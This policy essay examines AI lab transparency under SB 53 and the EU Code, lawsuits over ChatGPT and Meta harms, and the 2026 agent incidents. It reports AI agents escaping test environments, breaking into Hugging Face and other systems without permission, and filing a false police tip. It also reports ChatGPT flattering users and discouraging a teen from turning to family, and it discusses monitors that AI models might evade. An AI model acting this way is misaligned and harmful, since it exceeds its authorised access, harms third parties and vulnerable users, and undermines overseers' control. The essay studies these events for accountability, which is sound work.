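The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice covers models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. The act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the chapter write a safety framework and a report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been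 able to impose the same fines for breaking the act's safety rules as for missing training data summaries.

Legislators have mostly written existing practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. Such laws should change little at the most open labs. They may matter more at labs that had published little, and if a lab later wants to stop publishing.

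### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the new document will be the company's framework under the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy it has followed since 2023 will remain voluntary. It also states that much of the new document reflects practices Anthropic has followed for years.

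Two months later Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy with a third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table compares the three documents.

| | Scaling policy before February 2026 | Compliance framework, December 2025 | Scaling policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Enforceable under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training and release | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | No general commitment to pause |
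| Cyberattacks | Under assessment | Covered | Left out |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Covered | Left out |

Anthropic dropped cyberattacks and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy but kept them in its compliance framework because SB 53 names them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic did not explain the removal. The August 2026 update of the voluntary policy covers cyberattacks again.

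According to Williams and Freund, the older policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable, though an escape clause let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The February version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against theft of model weights by hostile governments is now only a recommendation.

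The same version commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Each report must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company decides between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it will publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. Anthropic still judges its own conduct and decides what to redact, and outside review is guaranteed only in narrow circumstances. But according to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

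Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble the assessments that SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to send to regulators. A lab that already has to write such an assessment can publish a version of it with little extra work, so the laws may have encouraged Anthropic to publish the reports. But the laws can't be the whole explanation, since other labs had the same duties and had not published similar reports.

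### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over one model soon raised the question of what it means to follow a safety framework. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described this as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, so the company could not rule out that it belonged in the High category.

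Under the framework, a High rating triggers several safeguards, including some against a model that deceives or works against its developers during heavy use inside the company. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed that it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months. But the monitoring reviewed activity only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the company shows that its protections are sufficient.

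In a note in the same section, OpenAI gave a reason why this did not matter. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cybersecurity rating required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

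The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

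OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, and its spokesperson said that tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. One result in the system card makes this conclusion less certain. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had published no threshold that outsiders could use to judge whether the model had it.

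SB 53 penalises large developers for not following their own frameworks and, separately, for making misleading statements about following them. The second rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the first has no such exemption, so OpenAI might be penalised even if it honestly misread its framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

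SB 53 may have prompted OpenAI to include the note about ambiguous wording. The law had just made misleading statements about compliance punishable, which gave OpenAI a reason to point out the mismatch itself. But it had published detailed system cards for years without any such law, and critics might have noticed the mismatch anyway.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a separate document for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a safety framework the company maintains for the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

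Parts of the new document repeat the older Preparedness Framework. The new document's top tier for cyberattacks and the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal.

The statutory framework also covers subjects and smaller disasters that the voluntary one doesn't.

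- It has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Except for the parts about AI improving itself, OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory".
- It applies to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
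- It lists harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires companies to consider. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework, according to Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. But the new document sets no tiers for it, so readers learn little beyond OpenAI's view that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

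The statutory framework requires less of OpenAI than the Preparedness Framework does when a model is too dangerous. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the statutory framework, it promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not promise to stop developing it. SB 53 requires a lab to follow its statutory framework, so California would now find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking the older pledge. The state could still act if OpenAI made misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

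The difference became important in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but thought the definition left room for dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level but promised to publish a technical report.

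The incident also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so Johnston asked why the safeguards that OpenAI had tied to long-range autonomy were not in place. In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Nolan's July article mentions no action by California over GPT-5.3-Codex.

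### Do binding promises get weaker?

Critics argue that labs promise less once their promises become enforceable. Suppose a lab promises to test its models every three months. Missing a test may bring criticism, and if the promise is binding, it can also bring a fine and help a plaintiff prove negligence. The lab can avoid these risks by promising to test "at appropriate intervals" instead. It may run the same tests as before, but outsiders can no longer tell whether it has missed one.

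Parts of OpenAI's statutory framework are worded so loosely that it would be hard to show the company had broken them. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and warns that other labs will copy the approach. Gallagher writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Illinois's audits could have the same problem.

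Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's February revision, which he led, points to a different cause. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, starting well before SB 53 became law in September 2025. His main objection was that strict commitments distort judgement. Once Anthropic declared that a model had certain capabilities, the old policy would have required security that he thought the company could not achieve in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

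Karnofsky also argued that a company may not be able to tell when it has crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build chemical or biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

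This explanation suggests that Anthropic would have weakened its policy without SB 53. But it also supports part of the critics' argument. If a voluntary promise can pressure staff to find a model harmless, a promise backed by fines could pressure them more. Companies may also aim for results just inside a limit. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the honesty test for which xAI's policy sets a limit of 50%.

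Williams and Freund give another reply, that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. They disliked the February revision at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals made them more positive. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the freedom SB 53 gives labs may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good standards.

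Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that labs could no longer abandon their commitments quietly. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment. It made the change publicly and explained it, but SB 53 did not require the company to do either, because the commitment was in its voluntary policy.

Louis Zhu's comparison of framework revisions also shows no sign that SB 53 made labs weaken their promises faster, though the sample is small. So far the law seems to have led Anthropic and OpenAI to write an extra document that is vaguer in places than their voluntary policies, which they have kept. Readers have lost little information, but some of the labs' most demanding promises are not in the documents the state can enforce.

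### Models that labs use only internally

A lab can use a model internally for months, for example to write code or help train the next model, before it sells access to it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a lab lets outsiders use a model. For internal use, a lab must describe its general approach in its published framework and send confidential summaries to the state.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about these models labs should disclose or make public. The paper lists 15 questions that labs should answer about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and gives priority to four:

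- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

SB 53 frameworks should describe safeguards in general terms. A lab could comply without publishing details of its human review, which would help outsiders judge how much a faulty or deceptive model could do unnoticed. For risks from models getting around oversight, OpenAI's statutory framework covers internally used models only "in some cases".

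Even an accurate description of a safeguard may not show how well it works. OpenAI wrote in the statutory framework that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing network access by default. The Hugging Face break-in happened less than two months later. The paper recommends that labs also disclose how they have tried to defeat their own safeguards. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found several new weaknesses when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

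Labs have disclosed some details that no law requires. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity, and that it had tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before wide internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. These examples suggest that labs can disclose information about internal models despite competition and security concerns. But a lab can withdraw an outside evaluator's access at any time, and SB 53 does not require outside evaluation.

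The paper also acknowledges that labs might examine their own governance less closely if they had to publish the details. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, but then the public has to trust regulators to read the reports and act on them.

### Securities law as a disclosure law

Securities law also makes AI labs disclose information. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that includes audited accounts and describes its main shareholders, its executives' pay, its significant lawsuits and the risks to investors. No system card contains most of this, and SB 53 doesn't require it. For outsiders judging how commercial pressure might affect Anthropic's safety decisions, the accounts and ownership details in its October 2026 filing may be more useful than the filing's 93 pages of risks.

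Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its models could outpace its safety measures. Its February scaling policy similarly said the company could not guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to speed up research dramatically. The prospectus brings the warning to investors who may never have opened a safety policy. But a risk section has a different purpose from a system card. It has to explain what could hurt the business, and it doesn't have to include the test results a reader would need to judge how likely the harm is.

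Liability also shapes the wording of these filings. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the filing without proving that the company meant to mislead them. SB 53 has an exception for statements made in good faith, but securities law has no such general exception for these filings, and in an offering that raises billions of dollars the damages could be far larger than California's fines. The legal protection that public companies usually have for forecasts also doesn't cover a first sale of shares. A cautious lawyer would therefore list every serious danger and avoid confident claims about safeguards. "Our monitoring may fail to detect sabotage" is much safer to publish than "our monitoring detects sabotage", and it can stay in the filing unchanged however well the monitoring works.

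A company can still be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+, and did not disclose it for months. During that time its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this (*In re Alphabet*), and the company later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic has already disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, so it would take a legal risk if it told investors only that this could happen.

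## Lawsuits over harm and labs' internal research

Investors and injured people can sue a company that hides a danger. Their suits may reveal a lab's internal research through discovery, or lead labs to do less of that research.

The suits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users are recent, and most of the new facts in them come from the users' own chat logs. Meta has faced similar suits over Facebook and Instagram for years, and lawyers in those cases have obtained its research and some of its internal legal advice.

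### What OpenAI published after the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from turning to his family and had helped him plan his death.

OpenAI published a blog post about users in crisis on the day a teenager's family sued it over his suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The post described where OpenAI's systems "can fall short", according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI was also planning parental controls, which followed in September, and considering a network of licensed professionals who could respond to users through ChatGPT, according to Insurance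 Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI wrote that recent "heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more now. The date and wording suggest that the suit, or news coverage of it, determined when the post appeared.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. The last column of the table applies those estimates to the 800 million weekly users Altman had reported earlier that month.

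| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. If 0.10% of users really showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag 0.08% of users correctly and about 0.07% wrongly. The total would be 0.15%, and nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms. If the detector missed more people and raised fewer false alarms, the true rate could be higher than 0.15%.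 OpenAI did not give the detector's error rates, so readers can't correct the figures.

The estimates were still new information. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* says its reporter knew of no other AI company of that size that had shared such data. OpenAI also disclosed poor results for a model it had already released. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated version. On emotional reliance, the scores were 50% and 97%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that its models handled badly, so these scores don't describe ordinary use.

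OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the new tests. The company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, so these disclosures could continue after the publicity about one lawsuit fades.

The Raine suit only partly explains what OpenAI published. OpenAI did not mention the suit in the October post, and some of the research began before the suit. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published studies of people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and in April the company explained why an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It also released the October estimates with news of an improved model, which made them less damaging. The suit probably sped up publication and may have persuaded OpenAI to include user numbers, but the company would probably have done much of the research anyway.

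### How later suits used OpenAI's publications

Ten days after OpenAI published its estimates, seven more plaintiffs sued. Tech Justice Law, a legal group involved in the cases, said OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google's Gemini. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards users needed. If the lawyers are right, the shortened testing fits the view that competition matters more than legal pressure.

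In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, who died by suicide in July 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), her lawyers use several of OpenAI's posts against it:

- In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", and that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The lawyers call this an admission and write that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing". The quoted words sound more like an admission of carelessness, but OpenAI published them nine weeks before Alice's death, so they may help to show that it had been warned.
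- In August 2025 OpenAI described how it can flag conversations and pass them to human reviewers. The lawyers argue that it could therefore have stepped in. But in that post OpenAI described human review of threats to other people, and said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger from its safety team's warnings and its own monitoring of users. In California, Carrier's strict liability claim for failure to warn also covers dangers that were "knowable" from the science of the time, so a lab can't count on avoiding liability by doing no research.

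The complaint's account of the facts does not include the October estimates. They appeared almost four months after Alice died, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew when she was using ChatGPT. They would be more useful to someone harmed after October 2025, because OpenAI could no longer say it was unaware of the scale of the problem.

Plaintiffs can also compare versions of a lab's published rules. Orlins, a public defender who writes a newsletter critical of OpenAI, reports in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that the company removed self-harm from its published list of banned content in February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died. Orlins connects the change to a steep rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

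The courts have not yet established most of these claims. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines make their allegations about OpenAI "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but don't know them first-hand. According to Orlins, OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use, got around its safeguards by saying he was writing a story, and received more than 100 suggestions to contact crisis services. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the judge can read them but the public can't check either side's excerpts against them.

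In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder and suicide to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the suit did not duplicate a related case in state court. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives much the same account of GPT-4o's testing on behalf of a man who survived a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October.

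Outsiders have also used users' chat logs to do research that OpenAI had not published. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs of Allan Brooks, one of the November plaintiffs, who had come to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures describe one extreme case, but OpenAI could run the same analysis on millions of conversations.

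### Florida's claim of concealment

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that they promised safety while withholding information about dangers to children, including self-harm and addiction. Attorney General James Uthmeier said at a news conference that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

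The evidence in the complaint is weaker than the accusation. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations on information and belief. The complaint cites no internal OpenAI study of harm to users. Its account of Altman overruling safety staff comes mainly from press reports, including a *New Yorker* article.

Some of the state's evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers comes from the company's own publications. The state quotes the GPT-4 technical report to argue that OpenAI has known since 2023 that ChatGPT could give advice on committing crimes, but leaves out OpenAI's description of the training it used to make the model's answers safer. The state also cites an MIT experiment in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, without mentioning that OpenAI helped run the experiment. The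 participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the reverse.

It is hard to argue that OpenAI concealed a risk it had described in a public report. But few parents read technical reports, and Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not warn that ChatGPT can be wrong. A court could decide that OpenAI informed researchers adequately but not its customers, which would give the company a strong reason to put clearer warnings in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI might also write its technical reports more cautiously, because Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each violation that the company knew or should have known was unfair or deceptive.

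### Meta's researchers and their lawyers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), gave journalists and Congress copies of the company's internal studies, including research on Instagram and teenage girls' body image. Facebook then published two of the leaked slide presentations with its own notes on how to read them.

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about how the company handled research after Haugen's leak. They said that within weeks of the leak Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, and that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of young people's safety in virtual reality. Meta had suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their work, and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta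 said that the employees had used a few examples to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

Meta's figure doesn't contradict the staff's account, because it leaves out how many studies the lawyers rejected and how much they changed the ones they approved. The staff described a reaction to a leak, but Meta already had reason to expect lawsuits, so their account can't separate the effects of the two.

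A court ruling in October 2025 gave stronger evidence that legal risk was one of the reasons. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers, and Judge Yvonne Williams examined messages that Meta had tried to withhold as privileged. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" research on teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed findings.

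Williams ruled that the crime-fraud exception applied, so privilege did not protect the messages. Williams had read them, so the ruling is better evidence than the recollections of staff who had fallen out with the company. But the judge decided only whether Meta had to hand over the messages, not whether it had broken the law. Judge Stein later declined to apply the exception in the copyright case against OpenAI.

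Lawyers for school districts suing Meta also allege that the company dropped a study because of its results. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta found in a 2020 project that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The lawyers say that Meta then ended the research and did not publish it. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. This is plausible, because if participants knew the study was about Facebook's effects, what they had heard about the company could have influenced their answers. But a company could also fix the method and repeat the study.

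### Internal studies in front of juries

In March 2026 two juries returned verdicts against Meta after hearing about its research. In Los Angeles, a young woman argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyers showed the jury Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found little connection between parental supervision and teenagers' control over their use of social media. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million.

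The state of New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety. The witnesses included Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had sent executives survey results about unwanted sexual advances towards teenagers on Instagram. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta disagreed with both verdicts.

The jurors also heard a lot of other evidence, so the verdicts don't show how much the studies mattered. But lawyers at any lab can see that surveys that staff ran to improve a product later helped plaintiffs sue over it.

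Meta now publishes regular figures on the rule-breaking content it removes from Facebook and Instagram, and in 2024 it began a programme to let selected academics study Instagram data on teenagers' well-being. Neither regularly informs the public about the company's internal surveys. The court cases have made old studies public but have not led Meta to publish new ones routinely.

The public has also learned about Meta's chatbots through a leak. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal document that allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said such conversations shouldn't be allowed and that it was revising the document, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Meta does not appear to have published estimates of how many of its chatbots' users show signs of crisis, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT.

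### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI also faces a dispute over research that is unlikely to help anyone sue. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of its economic research team had left in recent months, including Tom Cunningham, who had written the internal message about advocacy. Wired's sources said the company had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, such as lost jobs.

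After Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. He argued that OpenAI was responsible for outcomes because it puts AI into the world, and said he did not want it to avoid hard subjects. OpenAI told Wired that it had hired a chief economist, expanded the team's work and still studied where AI might cause disruption.

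The two accounts differ mainly over whether OpenAI was suppressing findings or choosing different projects. A list of papers that the team proposed and the company declined would help settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published one. If the economists are right, lawsuits are an unlikely cause, because someone who loses a job to AI would have difficulty suing the developer. But a forecast of mass unemployment might make politicians want to regulate OpenAI and customers think worse of it.

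### The 4% finding

Strauss and colleagues found that only 67 of 1,527 published generative AI papers (4%) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. They identified these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

The share at six American universities was also low, at 6%. If the five companies had matched it, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67 over more than five years. Universities don't sell chatbots and face much less risk from product lawsuits, so legal risk can't explain why there is so little research on these subjects overall. At most, it could help explain the gap between companies and universities.

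The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, including false statements and coding errors. As a share of all their papers, this was about twice the universities' rate. They published only six on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and two on copyright. Customers want accurate answers, so companies can profit from research on accuracy. Companies may publish less on the other subjects because the papers could embarrass them or help a plaintiff, or because the research has less commercial value.

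The keywords make these counts rough. A paper about emotional dependence or loneliness would not match unless it also used a listed word, such as "addictive" or "persuasive". But any paper whose abstract mentioned finance would count, and Strauss and colleagues classified only 18% of the finance papers as research on safety or reliability. They also excluded system cards, where labs often report their tests for persuasion.

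The study can't show that lawsuits caused the gap. It compares companies with universities, but not companies before and after they were sued, and its data end in March 2025, five months before the Raine suit. A count of published papers also can't show which studies a company did privately, stopped or never considered. The researchers attribute companies' secrecy to litigation risk combined with competition, which is reasonable, but their method doesn't test that explanation. They also blame labs' interest in remote catastrophic dangers, which could draw attention away from everyday harms even without legal risk.

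### What courts, regulators and the public receive

A lab can disclose the same study to an opponent in court, to a regulator or to the public. Each has different powers to request it, and the public often sees little of what the other two receive.

| Recipient | What the lab provides | Who chooses it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side in a lawsuit | Documents relevant to the case | Opposing lawyers, within limits set by the judge | Documents that lawyers file openly, show at trial or persuade a judge to unseal |
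| A regulator | Answers and documents | The regulator, within its legal powers | Often a summary, sometimes years later |
| The public | Posts, papers and system cards | Mostly the lab, apart from what disclosure laws require | Everything in them |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test for harm before and after release, what they do to protect children, how they make money from users' engagement and how they use personal information. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC can demand this information for a general study without accusing a company of breaking the law.

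The FTC can publish its conclusions but must generally protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Its earlier study of social media and video companies began with similar orders in December 2020, and the report came out in September 2024. Much of that report described the companies as a group, so readers often couldn't tell which company had done what. If the chatbot inquiry takes as long, the public will wait until 2029 for its findings.

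A plaintiff suing a company can still request a study that the company has given to the FTC, so the FTC's inquiry may give labs another reason not to do one. But the FTC also asks how each company tests for harm, so a company that has done no tests has to admit it to the regulator. In a lawsuit, that company would have fewer documents to hand over, and the public might never learn that the tests were missing.

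## Why labs disclosed the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) accessed other organisations' systems without permission while OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were training or testing them. The labs published accounts of many of these incidents, even though lawyers and critics could use the accounts against them. A lab might publish because the victim had already found out, a rival had disclosed its own incidents, officials had demanded answers, or a law or the lab's own policy required a report.

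The dates help rule out some of these explanations, since a lab that had already promised a report probably didn't publish it because of a later demand. Officials made three main demands that summer. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, sent Anthropic a list of questions on August 10, which it had no legal duty to answer. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, which is legally binding, on August 20.

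| Date | Publication | Promised before officials made demands? |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face | Published before any demand |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents | Published before any demand |
| August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute reports an incident from its own tests of a Claude model | No promise known, and none of the demands concerned the institute |
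| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | Yes, on July 21 |
| August 26 | METR's review | Yes, on July 29 |
| September 9 | Anthropic's longer analysis, with a fourth incident | No, Anthropic promised it on August 31, after Casar's first letter |
| Late September | OpenAI's account of its agents' conduct on US government websites | No, in July OpenAI had promised only to notify the services affected |
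| October 9 | Anthropic's report on further incidents, including a false police tip | No, Anthropic promised regular reports on September 9 |

### Hugging Face went first

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on July 19, and on July 20 staff found evidence that the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

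By then OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to The Decoder, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI.

It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, and that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It published nothing about those signals until after Hugging Face had spoken. OpenAI says the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, which would have kept them from disclosing it then.

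Other evidence suggests that OpenAI sometimes reports such failures unprompted. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the day before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after it got out of its test environment. OpenAI's own monitoring also raised the July 19 alert. OpenAI might therefore have found and reported the intrusion without Hugging Face's announcement, but the announcement probably explains why it did so within a day.

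Critics then asked for more. By July 24 they included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University. She said OpenAI should share "far more details of what happened", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI (2026) had said on July 21 that it would share more when its investigation was complete. On July 29 it added that it would publish a technical report "in the coming weeks", and that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would study the models' behaviour and publish their findings. The criticism did not prompt OpenAI's original promise, but it may have made that promise firmer and led OpenAI to bring in the outside reviewers.

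### A rival's disclosure

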